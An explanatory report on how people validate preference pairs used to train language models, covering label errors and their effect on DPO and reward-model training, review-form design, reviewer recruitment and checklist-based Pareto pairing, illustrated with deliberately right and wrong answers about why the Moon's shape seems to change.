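# Human validation of preference pairs for training language models to follow instructions

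## What a preference pair is and why people check it

A preference pair is an instruction to a language model with two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). Developers use these pairs late in a model's training, when it already writes fluent text, to push it towards the kind of answer people want. They also use them to test the systems that score answers. What a model learns from a pair depends on which answer is marked as better. A pair with the wrong answer marked looks like any other in the file, and so does one whose better answer was chosen for an unintended reason, such as its greater length. In human validation, people read pairs that are already marked and judge whether the marks can be trusted.

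### Where pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a developer gives a model an instruction, samples two answers from it and asks a person which is better. The form of the question varies. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training from human feedback, shows ChatGPT users with two answers side by side, visitors to the comparison site Chatbot Arena with an extra option for a tie, and Anthropic's early raters with an eight-point scale that has no middle. On a scale with no middle, a rater who cannot decide between two answers still has to pick one, and once the developer has reduced all the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", that arbitrary choice looks the same as a firm judgement.

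A cheaper method is to have an AI judge, which is a language model or scoring model, decide which answer is better. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, pairs answers that GPT-4 rated highly with answers it rated low. AI labels are not interchangeable with human ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge relabelled about 155,000 human-labelled pairs and matched the human choice on 68% of them.

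Developers can also make one answer worse on purpose. Lambert gives the instruction "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer prompts the model once with the lowercase rule and once without it, and marks the answer that obeys the rule as chosen. A few lines of code can check for capital letters, so nobody has to label the pair by hand. In mathematics, developers can similarly prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. These labels are among the most reliable, but the two answers still come from separate samples and may differ in length or content as well as in the intended feature.

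In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) question whether picking the better of two answers filters out any noise, and they filter the answers before people label them.

### How a model learns from a pair

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a score. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. In each training step it scores both answers of a pair, and the training program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns that gap into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. It does so with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small,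 is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where r is the score. The program adjusts the model a little so that the loss falls, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and moves on to the next pair. Later the developer trains the language model itself to write answers that get high scores.

A label error is a pair in which the worse answer is marked as better. Suppose a reward model already scores the better answer 2 points above the other. If the label is correct, the loss is about 0.13 and its slope is about 0.12, so the pair hardly changes the model. If the label is reversed, the gap becomes −2, the loss is about 2.13, and the slope is about 0.88. The slope determines how much the pair changes the model, so the reversed pair has roughly seven times the effect of the correct one, in the wrong direction. The effect is this large because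 the model had already ranked the answers correctly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For each answer, the program computes how much more probable the model in training makes it than the frozen copy does, takes the logarithm of that ratio and multiplies it by a constant, β. The result takes the place of the score in the loss above:

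$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Here π is the probability of the answer, given the instruction, under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under the frozen copy. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step is larger the more strongly the model ranks the pair against its label, and they report that training without this weighting can make the model degenerate. The weighting gives larger steps to pairs the model has not yet learned, but also to mislabeled pairs, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

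*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about standard DPO, which treats every label as correct, and notes that no learning is possible at a flip rate of 50%. If many people label similar pairs and one label in five is reversed, the gap that minimises the average loss is log 4, or about 1.4. The gap falls to zero when half the labels are reversed, so the model learns no preference.

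### How often labels are wrong

Researchers deliberately introduce label errors to study them under controlled conditions. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of training pairs. Naturally occurring errors are harder to count and probably not random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they are concentrated in complex or ambiguous instructions. It estimates error rates for three public datasets with human labels at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP.

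In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers, with the data in a different order for each model. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected answer even though they had been trained on these labels. One pair with a clear label averaged 9.16. In it, the user asks for a singer's home address, the chosen answer refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address. Another pair, for which it is hard to see what a label could mean, averaged 0.0027. Its instruction asks for help with a running routine, and the two answers are "What kind of running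 are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

As a cross-check, the same researchers had GPT-4 label a held-out set. It matched the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. This is decent evidence that many of the labels at the low end are wrong, but not proof, because the ten reward models were trained on the labels they were used to check, and their vote would not detect a preference that most raters shared, such as one for long answers.

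More recent datasets have the same problem. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five open DPO datasets. In four of them, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers suggest that some of the choices were arbitrary or were made between near-identical answers. The estimates for HH-RLHF also differ by method, with one giving a quarter and another 39%. When a label and a reward model disagree, someone has to read the pair to judge which is wrong.

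### First labelling and validation

People can read pairs at two points, and reports do not always specify which. One is first labelling, when the pair has no preference label yet. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared two long research reports at a time, had to choose the one they preferred, and wrote one to three sentences explaining why. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair. Their choices became the dataset.

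Validation starts from a label that already exists. In *Not What, But How* (2026), for example, two reviewers saw an answer with the label an AI judge had given it, and picked "correct" or "incorrect" from a drop-down menu. These reviewers judged single answers rather than pairs. Checking a label is quicker than labelling from scratch, but it is a weaker test in one respect, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label may go along with it.

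Teams validate preference pairs on three occasions, for different purposes. When a team cleans a training set, it wants to find bad pairs and then drop or repair them. Djuhera and colleagues point out that teams have little information for this, because few open datasets include human scores that justify the choice of answer, and others record only which answer won, not by how much.

Each pair matters more in a test set, because a wrong label there penalizes a scoring system for a correct judgment. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should let a remembered user preference guide its answer, pairs situations rather than answers, but its reviewers also had to confirm each pair's direction. Two people checked 200 pairs. Both confirmed the original direction for 180 and the opposite direction for 16. All 16 reversals were among the 107 pairs that the benchmark's makers had reworded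 before the check, and the original direction was confirmed for all 93 unchanged pairs. Anyone who edits a pair should probably not rely on its old label.

The last occasion for checking pairs is an audit of machine-made ones, in which reviewers read a sample to estimate the quality of a set too large to read in full. *Not What, But How* used 150 answers per judge to audit machine-made labels in this way, and spread the sample across countries, forums and types of question. An audit supports conclusions only about the material from which the sample came. *PairPref* keeps to this limit by reporting its rates for the revised sample and making no claim from them about the original 1,227 pairs.

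### The Moon example

The rest of this report uses one example. The instruction is: "In two sentences, tell a seven-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape." Here are four answers.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct and plain | The Sun always lights up half of the Moon. As the Moon goes around us, we see more or less of that bright half, so its shape seems to change. |
| Correct and technical | The Sun always illuminates one hemisphere of the Moon. As the Moon completes its orbit, the fraction of that illuminated hemisphere visible from Earth varies, which alters its apparent shape. |
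| Wrong and plain | The Earth makes a big shadow out in space. As the Moon goes around us, that shadow covers up more or less of it, so its shape seems to change. |
| Wrong and technical | The Earth casts an extensive umbra into surrounding space. As the Moon completes its orbit, the fraction of its disc obscured by that umbra varies, which alters its apparent shape. |

NASA's *What Are the Moon's Phases?*, a page for children, gives the correct explanation. The Earth casts a shadow, but the Moon enters it only during a lunar eclipse. Each answer has two sentences and 30 words, so a reader can't choose between them by length. Four answers make six possible pairs.

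| Pair | What differs | What a preference for the first answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain / wrong and plain | Correctness | The correct explanation won |
| Correct and technical / wrong and technical | Correctness | The correct explanation won |
| Correct and plain / correct and technical | Style | The plain style won |
| Wrong and plain / wrong and technical | Style, with no correct answer | The plain style won, on a false explanation |
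| Correct and plain / wrong and technical | Both, in the same direction | Nothing about which difference decided |
| Correct and technical / wrong and plain | Both, in opposite directions | Correctness outweighed style |

A pair can have a correct label and still be poorly suited to its purpose. Of the six pairs, the one with a correct, plain answer and a wrong, technical one is the easiest to label, and informed reviewers will agree on the right label. Yet a reward model could learn from it that everyday words are better than technical ones and learn nothing about the Moon. The difference in style is a confound, a second difference between the answers that could explain a preference meant to be based on correctness.

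By contrast, reviewers may well disagree about the pair that sets correctness against style, since one answer is true but too hard for a child to understand and the other is clear but false. Someone has to decide beforehand whether correctness or style matters more. Once that is settled, the pair is a useful test, because a scoring system that rewards pleasant wording will fail it.

The example shows the need for four checks. One is whether the chosen answer is clearly more correct, which takes knowledge that reviewers may lack. According to *Learning about Phases of the Moon and Eclipses*, a review of research for teachers, the Earth's-shadow explanation is the most common misconception on the subject among children and adults.

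Reviewers have to check whether the styles differ as intended and whether anything else has changed. NASA's *Moon Phases* gives the length of the cycle as 29.5 days. If the technical answer had included that figure, a reviewer might have chosen it for the extra fact rather than its style. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), reviewers checked pairs where one answer displays citations to see whether that answer added new facts and whether any name, date or number differed.

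Whether an answer's style suits the instruction is separate from whether the answer is correct. Both answers here are correct, but the one in plain words is better because the reader is seven. If the instruction specified an astronomy student instead, the technical answer might be better.

The last check is whether reviewers agree, since one person's verdict can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small and the choices were a matter of personal taste, so consistency would hopefully be higher on questions of fact. Even then, two reviewers who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer.

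## Writing the review questions and choosing the reviewers

A review form limits what reviewers can report. If it only has a button for each answer, a reviewer who finds both answers false still has to pick one, and the file will record that choice as a preference.

### Which options to give

A forced-choice form gives reviewers only two options. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used one in *PADMÉ* to validate 150 machine-made pairs. Each pair consisted of two conversations between an AI agent and a simulated customer, and three reviewers had to pick the better one on a named criterion such as friendliness. A forced choice stops reviewers from skipping hard pairs, but it also records their guesses as judgments. If reviewers can't tell which answer is better in 20% of pairs, about half of their guesses will match the existing label by luck, raising the share of confirmed labels by 10 percentage points.

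Chang and colleagues also had reviewers mark each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. The two panels of three reviewers gave six pairs of people who had judged the same items. All six pairs agreed more often on the items where both people were certain. In the least consistent pair, agreement rose from 56% to 73%. A confidence rating takes one click and lets the team set the guesses aside later.

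The alternative is a tie option, which reviewers use at very different rates. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, allowed a tie when two answers were indistinguishable in quality, and reviewers chose it in 4.9% of judgements. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), reviewers chose the option "None" in 20%. The two projects differed in their answers and reviewers as well as their wording, so a tie rate from one project is a poor guide to the rate in another.

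A tie on correctness is also ambiguous. It can mean that both answers are right, as with the two correct Moon answers, or that both are wrong, as with the two incorrect ones, and neither should be a chosen answer. If the reviewer doesn't know the subject, it may only mean "I don't know". A form should offer "both good", "both bad" and "cannot tell" as separate options, because each needs a different action. The team might keep two good answers as a style pair and drop two bad ones, while a pair marked "cannot tell" should go to another reviewer.

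Graded options record how much better an answer is. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of AI judges on instructions that combine text and pictures, used five steps, from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study called the difference "a little better" in 44% of judgements and "much better" in 36%. More than half of their preferences were therefore slight, which a two-button form would not have recorded. People draw the line between "better" and "much better" in different places, so grades are less comparable across reviewers than the direction of preference. A team that collects grades can still reduce them to a direction later.

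### One overall question or one per criterion

Lyu and colleagues asked reviewers for a single verdict. Their guideline listed five things to consider: whether the answer follows the instruction precisely, whether it is helpful, whether its language is natural, whether it is accurate, and which answer the reviewer prefers. The guideline did not rank these, so when one Moon answer is more accurate and the other sounds more natural, each reviewer has to decide alone which matters more.

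The single question still has advantages. It is quick, it matches the label used in training, and it lets reviewers account for faults that nobody foresaw when writing the form. But it doesn't show why an answer won, and validation often depends on that. If a developer built a pair to differ in style and reviewers prefer the plain answer, their preference confirms little unless the team knows they were responding to the style.

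In the study by Chang and colleagues, each reviewer judged a pair on one criterion, with a definition that also stated what to ignore. For friendliness, the definition ended "Judge the manner, not whether the request was resolved." The majority of reviewers agreed with the proposed label on 45 of 50 pairs for friendliness, 34 of 50 for whether the customer's problem was settled, and 31 of 50 for clarity. The overall figure, 73%, does not show that reviewers agreed with the labels for clarity much less often than with those for friendliness. However, separate questions take more time per pair, and a reviewer who likes an answer may rate it highly on every criterion.

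Yasunaga and colleagues combined the two approaches for their general instructions. For each pair, three reviewers first judged whether each answer was correct and then which was better. If the majority found one answer correct and the other incorrect, the pair became a test of correctness. If both answers were correct, or both incorrect, the comparison decided the label and the pair became a test of preference. The researchers dropped a pair when the majority saw no difference or when all three reviewers gave different verdicts.

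In *CHEEMS*, a project on Chinese reward models (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), reviewers scored every answer against written criteria, directly compared only those with equal scores, and then checked the final ranking against the scores. If the ranking contradicts the scores, the reviewer knows to look again.

### Judging answers singly or in pairs

Many developers assume that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 reviewers were computer science graduate students who had attended an hour of training. Two students judged each item in both formats. In one, they rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose A, B or None, and gave the size of the difference. The researchers ran the two formats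 at different times and reshuffled the items.

To compare the formats, the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer. Two students reached the same verdict on 59% of items when they compared the answers directly and on 54% when the verdict came from ratings. If a "None" from either student also counts as compatible, agreement is higher for ratings (86%) than for direct comparison (81%). Neither format was clearly more reliable.

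The two formats produced different labels. Students' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings 60% of the time and favored the other answer 12% of the time. The students also disagreed with each other on mostly different items in each format, with an overlap of about a quarter. An item that looks ambiguous in a pairwise check may therefore be clear when people rate the answers one by one.

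This carries over only partly, because the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, and a student may well have interpreted it differently on the two occasions. A narrow question such as "Is this explanation correct?" leaves less room for that. When reviewers check correctness, judging each answer separately also reveals pairs in which both are wrong. A difference in style is easier to see with the answers side by side.

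### Hiding the label and shuffling the answers

The safest way to keep a proposed label from swaying reviewers is to hide it, ask them for their own verdict, and have a program compare the two. Chang and colleagues hid the proposed label, the instructions used to make one conversation deliberately worse, and the verdicts of the AI judges that had already filtered the pairs. The majority of reviewers agreed with the label on 110 of 150 unfiltered pairs. Agreement would probably have been higher if reviewers had seen the labels, even though the labels would have been no better.

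Reviewers also shouldn't know where each answer came from. A reviewer who knows that one answer came from a large, well-known model and the other from a small one has a reason to prefer the first before reading either. File names, signatures and phrases in which a model identifies itself can all reveal the source, so someone has to check for them.

Random order helps hide which answer was labelled as better. Datasets usually list the chosen answer first, and a reviewer who notices this will stop reading closely. Random order also protects against reviewers favouring one position, although the evidence for this bias is weaker in people than in models. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured the later answer, while their human reviewers showed no significant preference for either position. Shuffling takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. Chang and colleagues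 checked the order after shuffling and found that the conversation labelled as better came second in 511 of 1,000 pairs.

Sometimes a reviewer has to see the earlier verdict, for example when a few senior people check the work of many others. Wen and colleagues mixed items with known answers into these checks, so a checker who approves everything will approve some known mistakes and the team will notice.

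### What changed when one team rewrote its instructions

Yasunaga and colleagues ran several pilots before the main review because their reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Some reviewers were flagging points that nobody could settle from the picture, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

The researchers made three changes. They told reviewers to count only major errors, meaning things that were objectively wrong. They also told reviewers to count major omissions, since "this is a photo of a person" is true but useless as a detailed caption. Finally, they explained that a major error could be a misreading of the picture, faulty reasoning, or a false statement of fact.

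After the changes, the share of correctness judgements on which all three reviewers agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For comparisons, the rate of "non-disagreement", presumably the share without conflicting preferences, rose from 0.63 to 0.75. If the three reviewers judged independently and were equally likely to reach the usual verdict, the first gain implies that each would have departed from that verdict about 9% of the time, down from about 15%.

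These figures come from successive pilots with no comparison group that kept the old instructions, so practice may account for part of the gain. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate. Reviewers who ignore small errors will agree more often partly because they have fewer things to disagree about. Ignoring small errors to gain agreement is reasonable for a benchmark of clearly right and wrong answers.

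Even tested instructions can contain mistakes. In the final form by Yasunaga and colleagues, the entry for "reasoning error" mistakenly describes an answer with accurate reasoning and a consistent conclusion. In a worked example from the guideline by Lyu and colleagues, the true average is 4.8, response A gives 5, and response B gives 4.75. The explanation attributes 4.75 to response 1 but then directs reviewers to select 2. Someone who didn't write the form should work through it once before reviewers see it.

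That worked example also trains reviewers to choose the less wrong of two wrong answers. This makes sense for judging relative preference, but reviewers checking correctness need a way to reject both.

### Choosing and training reviewers

Lyu and colleagues recruited reviewers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They accepted native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier work. Fifty people took a test of ten pairs in which the better answer was easy to identify. They had to get at least nine pairs right to pass, and the researchers recruited 16 of them.

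Someone who picks answers at random has about a 1% chance of passing such a test. Someone who gets 80% of easy pairs right still passes 38% of the time, so ten questions screen out guessers much better than they screen out mediocre reviewers. Because the pairs are easy, the test measures attention more than knowledge. A careful person who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases could still get all ten right. A team that needs reviewers who know a subject has to include questions on that subject.

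The 16 reviewers supplied four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs. Each judgement took about 180 seconds and reviewers earned $16 an hour, so a judgement cost about 80 cents and a pair about $3.20. The reviewers knew they were paid by time, not by the number of pairs, which removes one reason to rush.

Wen and colleagues relied on 29 professional reviewers with bachelor's degrees, who worked eight-hour days and could use any tool to check facts. The team assigned work by subject knowledge and past performance. Two reviewers independently judged each instruction's answers, which the researchers call double-blind annotation, and had to reach 90% agreement. If they differed, they discussed the case using the written guidelines rather than personal taste. Cases they could not resolve went to the data delivery team, then to data operations, and finally to the developers. Afterwards the delivery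 team re-checked 30% of the work, data operations re-checked another 30%, and the research team validated the result. A smaller project won't have this many layers, but it can still require reviewers to refer to the guidelines when they discuss disagreements, because otherwise the more confident reviewer could prevail.

Experts cost far more: Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour for specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects. At HREF's speed, three expert judgements on one pair would cost about $37.50, and hard material surely takes longer. But experts can find errors that an answer key misses. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers began with solutions whose final answers were correct, then removed 40% of the samples because experts found flawed reasoning in them. They didn't test crowd workers on the same solutions, so the results don't show how many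 of those flaws cheaper reviewers would have caught. It seems sensible to pay for experts where lay readers can't check the claim, and to use trained lay readers for style and suitability.

Colleagues are another common choice. All six reviewers in the study by Chang et al. worked at the same company as the researchers. They knew the technology and received only $50 each. But colleagues may also know what result a team hopes for, which is another reason to hide the labels.

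### When a reviewer hands the task to a chatbot

Having people validate machine-made labels serves little purpose if they ask a chatbot for the answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowd workers to collect free text, 44 had seen responses written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 researchers reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

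All of this concerns tasks in which people write text, so it doesn't show how often people use a chatbot to choose between two answers. The temptation is probably similar, since anyone can paste a pair into a chatbot and ask which answer is better. Detection is harder because a click on "Answer 1" has no writing style, so reviewers' speed is the only one of the two main signs left to check. The researchers who had spotted the problem relied mainly on a machine-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of them.

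Precautions don't always prevent machine-written responses. Of the 31 researchers who found such responses despite taking precautions, 21 had warned workers, 19 had used attention checks and 10 had disabled copy and paste. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning may give workers the idea of using AI. For a pairwise review, the more promising measures are to record the time per item, to ask for a few words of evidence from the answer, and to let reviewers disclose AI use without penalty. High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out AI use, because two reviewers who consult the same chatbot will also agree with each other.

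### A review form for the Moon example

The form below works for all six Moon pairs. The reviewer sees the instruction and two answers, numbered 1 and 2 in random order, but not the label or the source. A program has already counted the sentences and words, so reviewers don't have to.

A short note before the questions defines a major error as a false statement or a gap that leaves the child with the wrong explanation. Harmless simplifications do not count. Without this note, a well-informed reviewer might mark the correct answers as wrong, because they state that the Sun always lights up half of the Moon, which isn't strictly true during a lunar eclipse.

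| Question | Options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does Answer 1 correctly explain why the Moon seems to change shape? | Yes / No (copy the wrong words) / I don't know | A separate verdict on each answer reveals pairs in which both are wrong. The copied words give a second reviewer something to check. |
| 2. Does Answer 2 correctly explain it? | Same as above | Same as above. |
| 3. Which answer uses more everyday words? | 1, much / 1, slightly / No difference / 2, slightly / 2, much | This checks the intended difference in style without revealing which answer the developer meant to be plain. |
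| 4. Apart from errors you have marked, does either answer contain information that the other lacks? | No / Yes (state what) | This catches confounds such as an extra fact. |
| 5. Which answer could a seven-year-old follow more easily, whether or not it is true? | 1 / 2 / Both equally / Neither | Simple words and a suitable style are different things. The last clause keeps correctness out of the verdict. |
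| 6. Which answer is better overall? A correct answer beats an incorrect one, however it is written. | 1, much / 1, slightly / Equally good / 2, slightly / 2, much / Both unacceptable / Cannot tell | This is the verdict to compare with the hidden label. The rule settles the conflict between correctness and style in advance. |
| 7. How sure are you of your overall verdict? | Guess / Leaning / Certain | The team can separate guesses from firm verdicts. |
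| 8. Did you look anything up or use an AI tool? Your pay does not depend on this. | No / Yes (state which) | An honest answer is better evidence than a suspicion based on speed. |

The questions about correctness come first so that reviewers settle the facts before considering an answer's appeal. In the pair with the correct, technical answer and the wrong, plain one, an informed reviewer marks the plain answer as wrong and copies out "that shadow covers up more or less of it". The reviewer then finds the plain answer more everyday and easier for a child to understand, but still chooses the technical one overall. A reviewer who marks the plain answer as wrong and then chooses it has overlooked the rule, and the team can ask them to look again.

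The form can't identify a reviewer who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, because that person's answers would be as consistent as those of a reviewer who knows the correct explanation. The qualification test therefore has to include pairs about the Moon.

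## Checking that one answer is clearly more correct

A qualification test can't rule out every misconception, so reviewers also need something to compare the answers with. Depending on the instruction, this may be a known result, a reliable source or a list of requirements. One answer is clearly more correct if it passes the comparison and the other fails, and a second person making the same comparison agrees.

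### Three kinds of instruction

In mathematics and programming, reviewers can compare answers with a known result. Before anyone reads the answers, someone solves the problem without a time limit or writes tests that a correct program has to pass. A script then checks each answer against the solution or runs it on the tests. Even if only one answer passes, a reviewer still has to read both, because the passing answer may contain faulty reasoning, as Yasunaga and colleagues' experts often found, or the failing answer may be correct but in a different form from the key, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

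Tests catch only the errors they cover. APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, has an average of 34 tests per problem. People who check programs by hand write far fewer. In a pilot for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), student reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a faulty program can easily pass so few. Giving reviewers a full set of tests prepared in advance is safer.

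Scripts can also check some requirements on an answer's form. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark of instructions that scripts can check, such as to end an email with a particular sentence. Someone should still look at the failures, because a script that requires an exact match will reject the right sentence if the model puts it in bold.

When an instruction asks for facts, the reviewer splits each answer into separate claims and marks the ones the answer depends on. The reviewer then checks these against an independent source, notes the source, and gives each answer a verdict. The plainly worded but wrong answer about the Moon correctly says that the Earth makes a big shadow in space and that the Moon goes around us. Its explanation, however, depends on the false claim that the shadow changes the Moon's shape by covering it. A reviewer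 who reads the answer as a whole may miss this error because most of the statements are true.

Reviewers also need to know whether to check an answer against the facts or against a text supplied with the instruction. If the instruction is to summarise an article that contains a mistake, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses separate criteria for faithfulness to the supplied text, factual correctness, sound reasoning and following the instruction.

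Many instructions contain several constraints, such as a length limit, a required topic and a tone. For these instructions, a reviewer writes a checklist of the constraints, and a second person checks that it omits and adds nothing. Scripts check countable constraints, such as length. For the rest, reviewers decide separately whether each answer meets each constraint before forming an overall opinion. The team then needs a rule for comparing the two answers' yes-or-no verdicts.

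### The Pareto rule in IF-RewardBench

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) used such checklists to build *IF-RewardBench*, a test for AI judges. They began with about 24,600 instructions, some from real use, some from 14 existing benchmarks and some written by language models. People removed instructions that were ambiguous or needed highly specialised knowledge, so reviewers faced far fewer questions they could not answer. A language model drafted the missing checklists and people corrected all of them. The final set has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each.

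The researchers used 16 models across the set, but a single model wrote all eight answers to each instruction. This reduces confounds such as style and writing quality, although answers from one model still vary.

The researchers checked answers with scripts where they had them. For the remaining instructions, they recruited 22 college students, who had to pass a test first. Two students judged each answer against every constraint. A third person made spot checks, judged the disputed cases again and discussed them with the others until they agreed.

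To turn these verdicts into pairs, the researchers used Pareto dominance, an idea from economics. Two answers form a pair only if one is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. If $m_{A,k}$ is 1 when answer A meets constraint k and 0 when it doesn't, A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one when

$$m_{A,k} \ge m_{B,k} \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad m_{A,k} > m_{B,k} \text{ for at least one } k$$

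The Moon instruction has three constraints. The table adds a fifth answer, which is correct and plain but runs to three sentences.

| Answer | Two sentences | Correct explanation | Suits a seven-year-old | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Correct and technical | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Wrong and plain | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Wrong and technical | Yes | No | No | 1 |
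| Correct and plain, too long | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Five answers make ten possible pairs, and six satisfy the rule. The correct, plain answer of two sentences beats the other four. The correct, technical answer and the wrong, plain one each beat the wrong, technical one. Those two can't be paired with each other because each is better on one constraint.

Counting constraints would give a different result for the answer that is too long. It meets two constraints and the wrong, technical answer meets one, so a count would prefer the long answer. The Pareto rule doesn't pair them, because the wrong answer meets the two-sentence limit that the long one exceeds. Almost everyone would accept an extra sentence in exchange for a true explanation, but the rule doesn't consider which constraint matters more, so it misses some useful pairs. A team that has already decided that correctness outranks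 style, as in the review form for the Moon example, can label more pairs than the rule allows.

The rule also accepts a pair made of the two wrong answers, with the plain one as the chosen answer. It requires the chosen answer to be no worse on any constraint, and a false answer can meet that requirement. In the finished benchmark, the answers met 74.6% of their constraints, so many chosen answers probably still broke at least one.

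Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how badly an answer breaks a constraint. If the limit is two sentences, answers with three and twelve sentences both get a "no". The researchers therefore had two reviewers read every pair that passed the Pareto rule and re-check its verdicts. The reviewers removed pairs in which both answers broke a constraint but the rejected one broke it less severely. They also removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in style, format or writing quality, or in which the rejected answer was better in these respects. The researchers kept only the pairs that both reviewers confirmed. These 9,145 pairs were 71.2% of those that had passed the rule, which puts the earlier total at about 12,800. Eight answers per instruction make 28 possible pairs, of which fewer than 11 remained on average.

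Agreement on the constraints, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.67 in the first round of judgements and a very high 0.87 in the re-check. The first figure is a better guide to how hard the questions are for someone who hasn't seen an earlier verdict. By the re-check, the team had already settled its disagreements, and the reviewers were checking existing verdicts, which people tend to accept.

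Reviewers who had not worked on the dataset then repeated the constraint judgements. The researchers ranked the answers by the share of constraints each reviewer judged them to meet, and compared this ranking with the final pairs using Kendall's correlation. A value of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and 0 means that equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order. The human reviewers scored 0.755, and Gemini-3-Pro, the best AI judge in the study, scored 0.609. Without ties, these scores would correspond to about 88% and 80% of pairs in the right order, but a ranking by constraint counts often contains ties.

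Two people had confirmed the label on every pair, yet careful new annotators who followed the same procedure still did not fully reproduce those labels. It would therefore be strange to expect an AI judge to match them perfectly.

AI judges did better with the checklist than when they compared whole answers directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.395 with the checklist and 0.288 without it, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.572 with it and 0.513 without it. The judges were most reliable on numbers and format, and weakest on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation. In the Moon example, "two sentences" is therefore easier for them to check than "a seven-year-old".

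### When both answers are right or both are wrong

If both answers in a pair are correct, correctness can't justify labeling one as better. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, found many such pairs in existing datasets, with labels that seemed to reflect little more than one person's taste. They rewrote each pair until one answer was objectively better, or discarded it if that was too difficult. A team can do the same, or keep the pair for comparing styles.

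A pair of wrong answers is a poor training example, even though one is usually less wrong, because training on it raises the probability of one wrong answer relative to the other and never shows the model the right one. The usual fix is to sample more answers until one is correct, or to ask an expert to correct one. If no sample is marked correct, someone should check the answer key before concluding that the model is at fault. When a prompt has many constraints, there may be no perfect answer. It is then reasonable to keep a pair that satisfies the Pareto rule, as long as the file records that the chosen answer is flawed.

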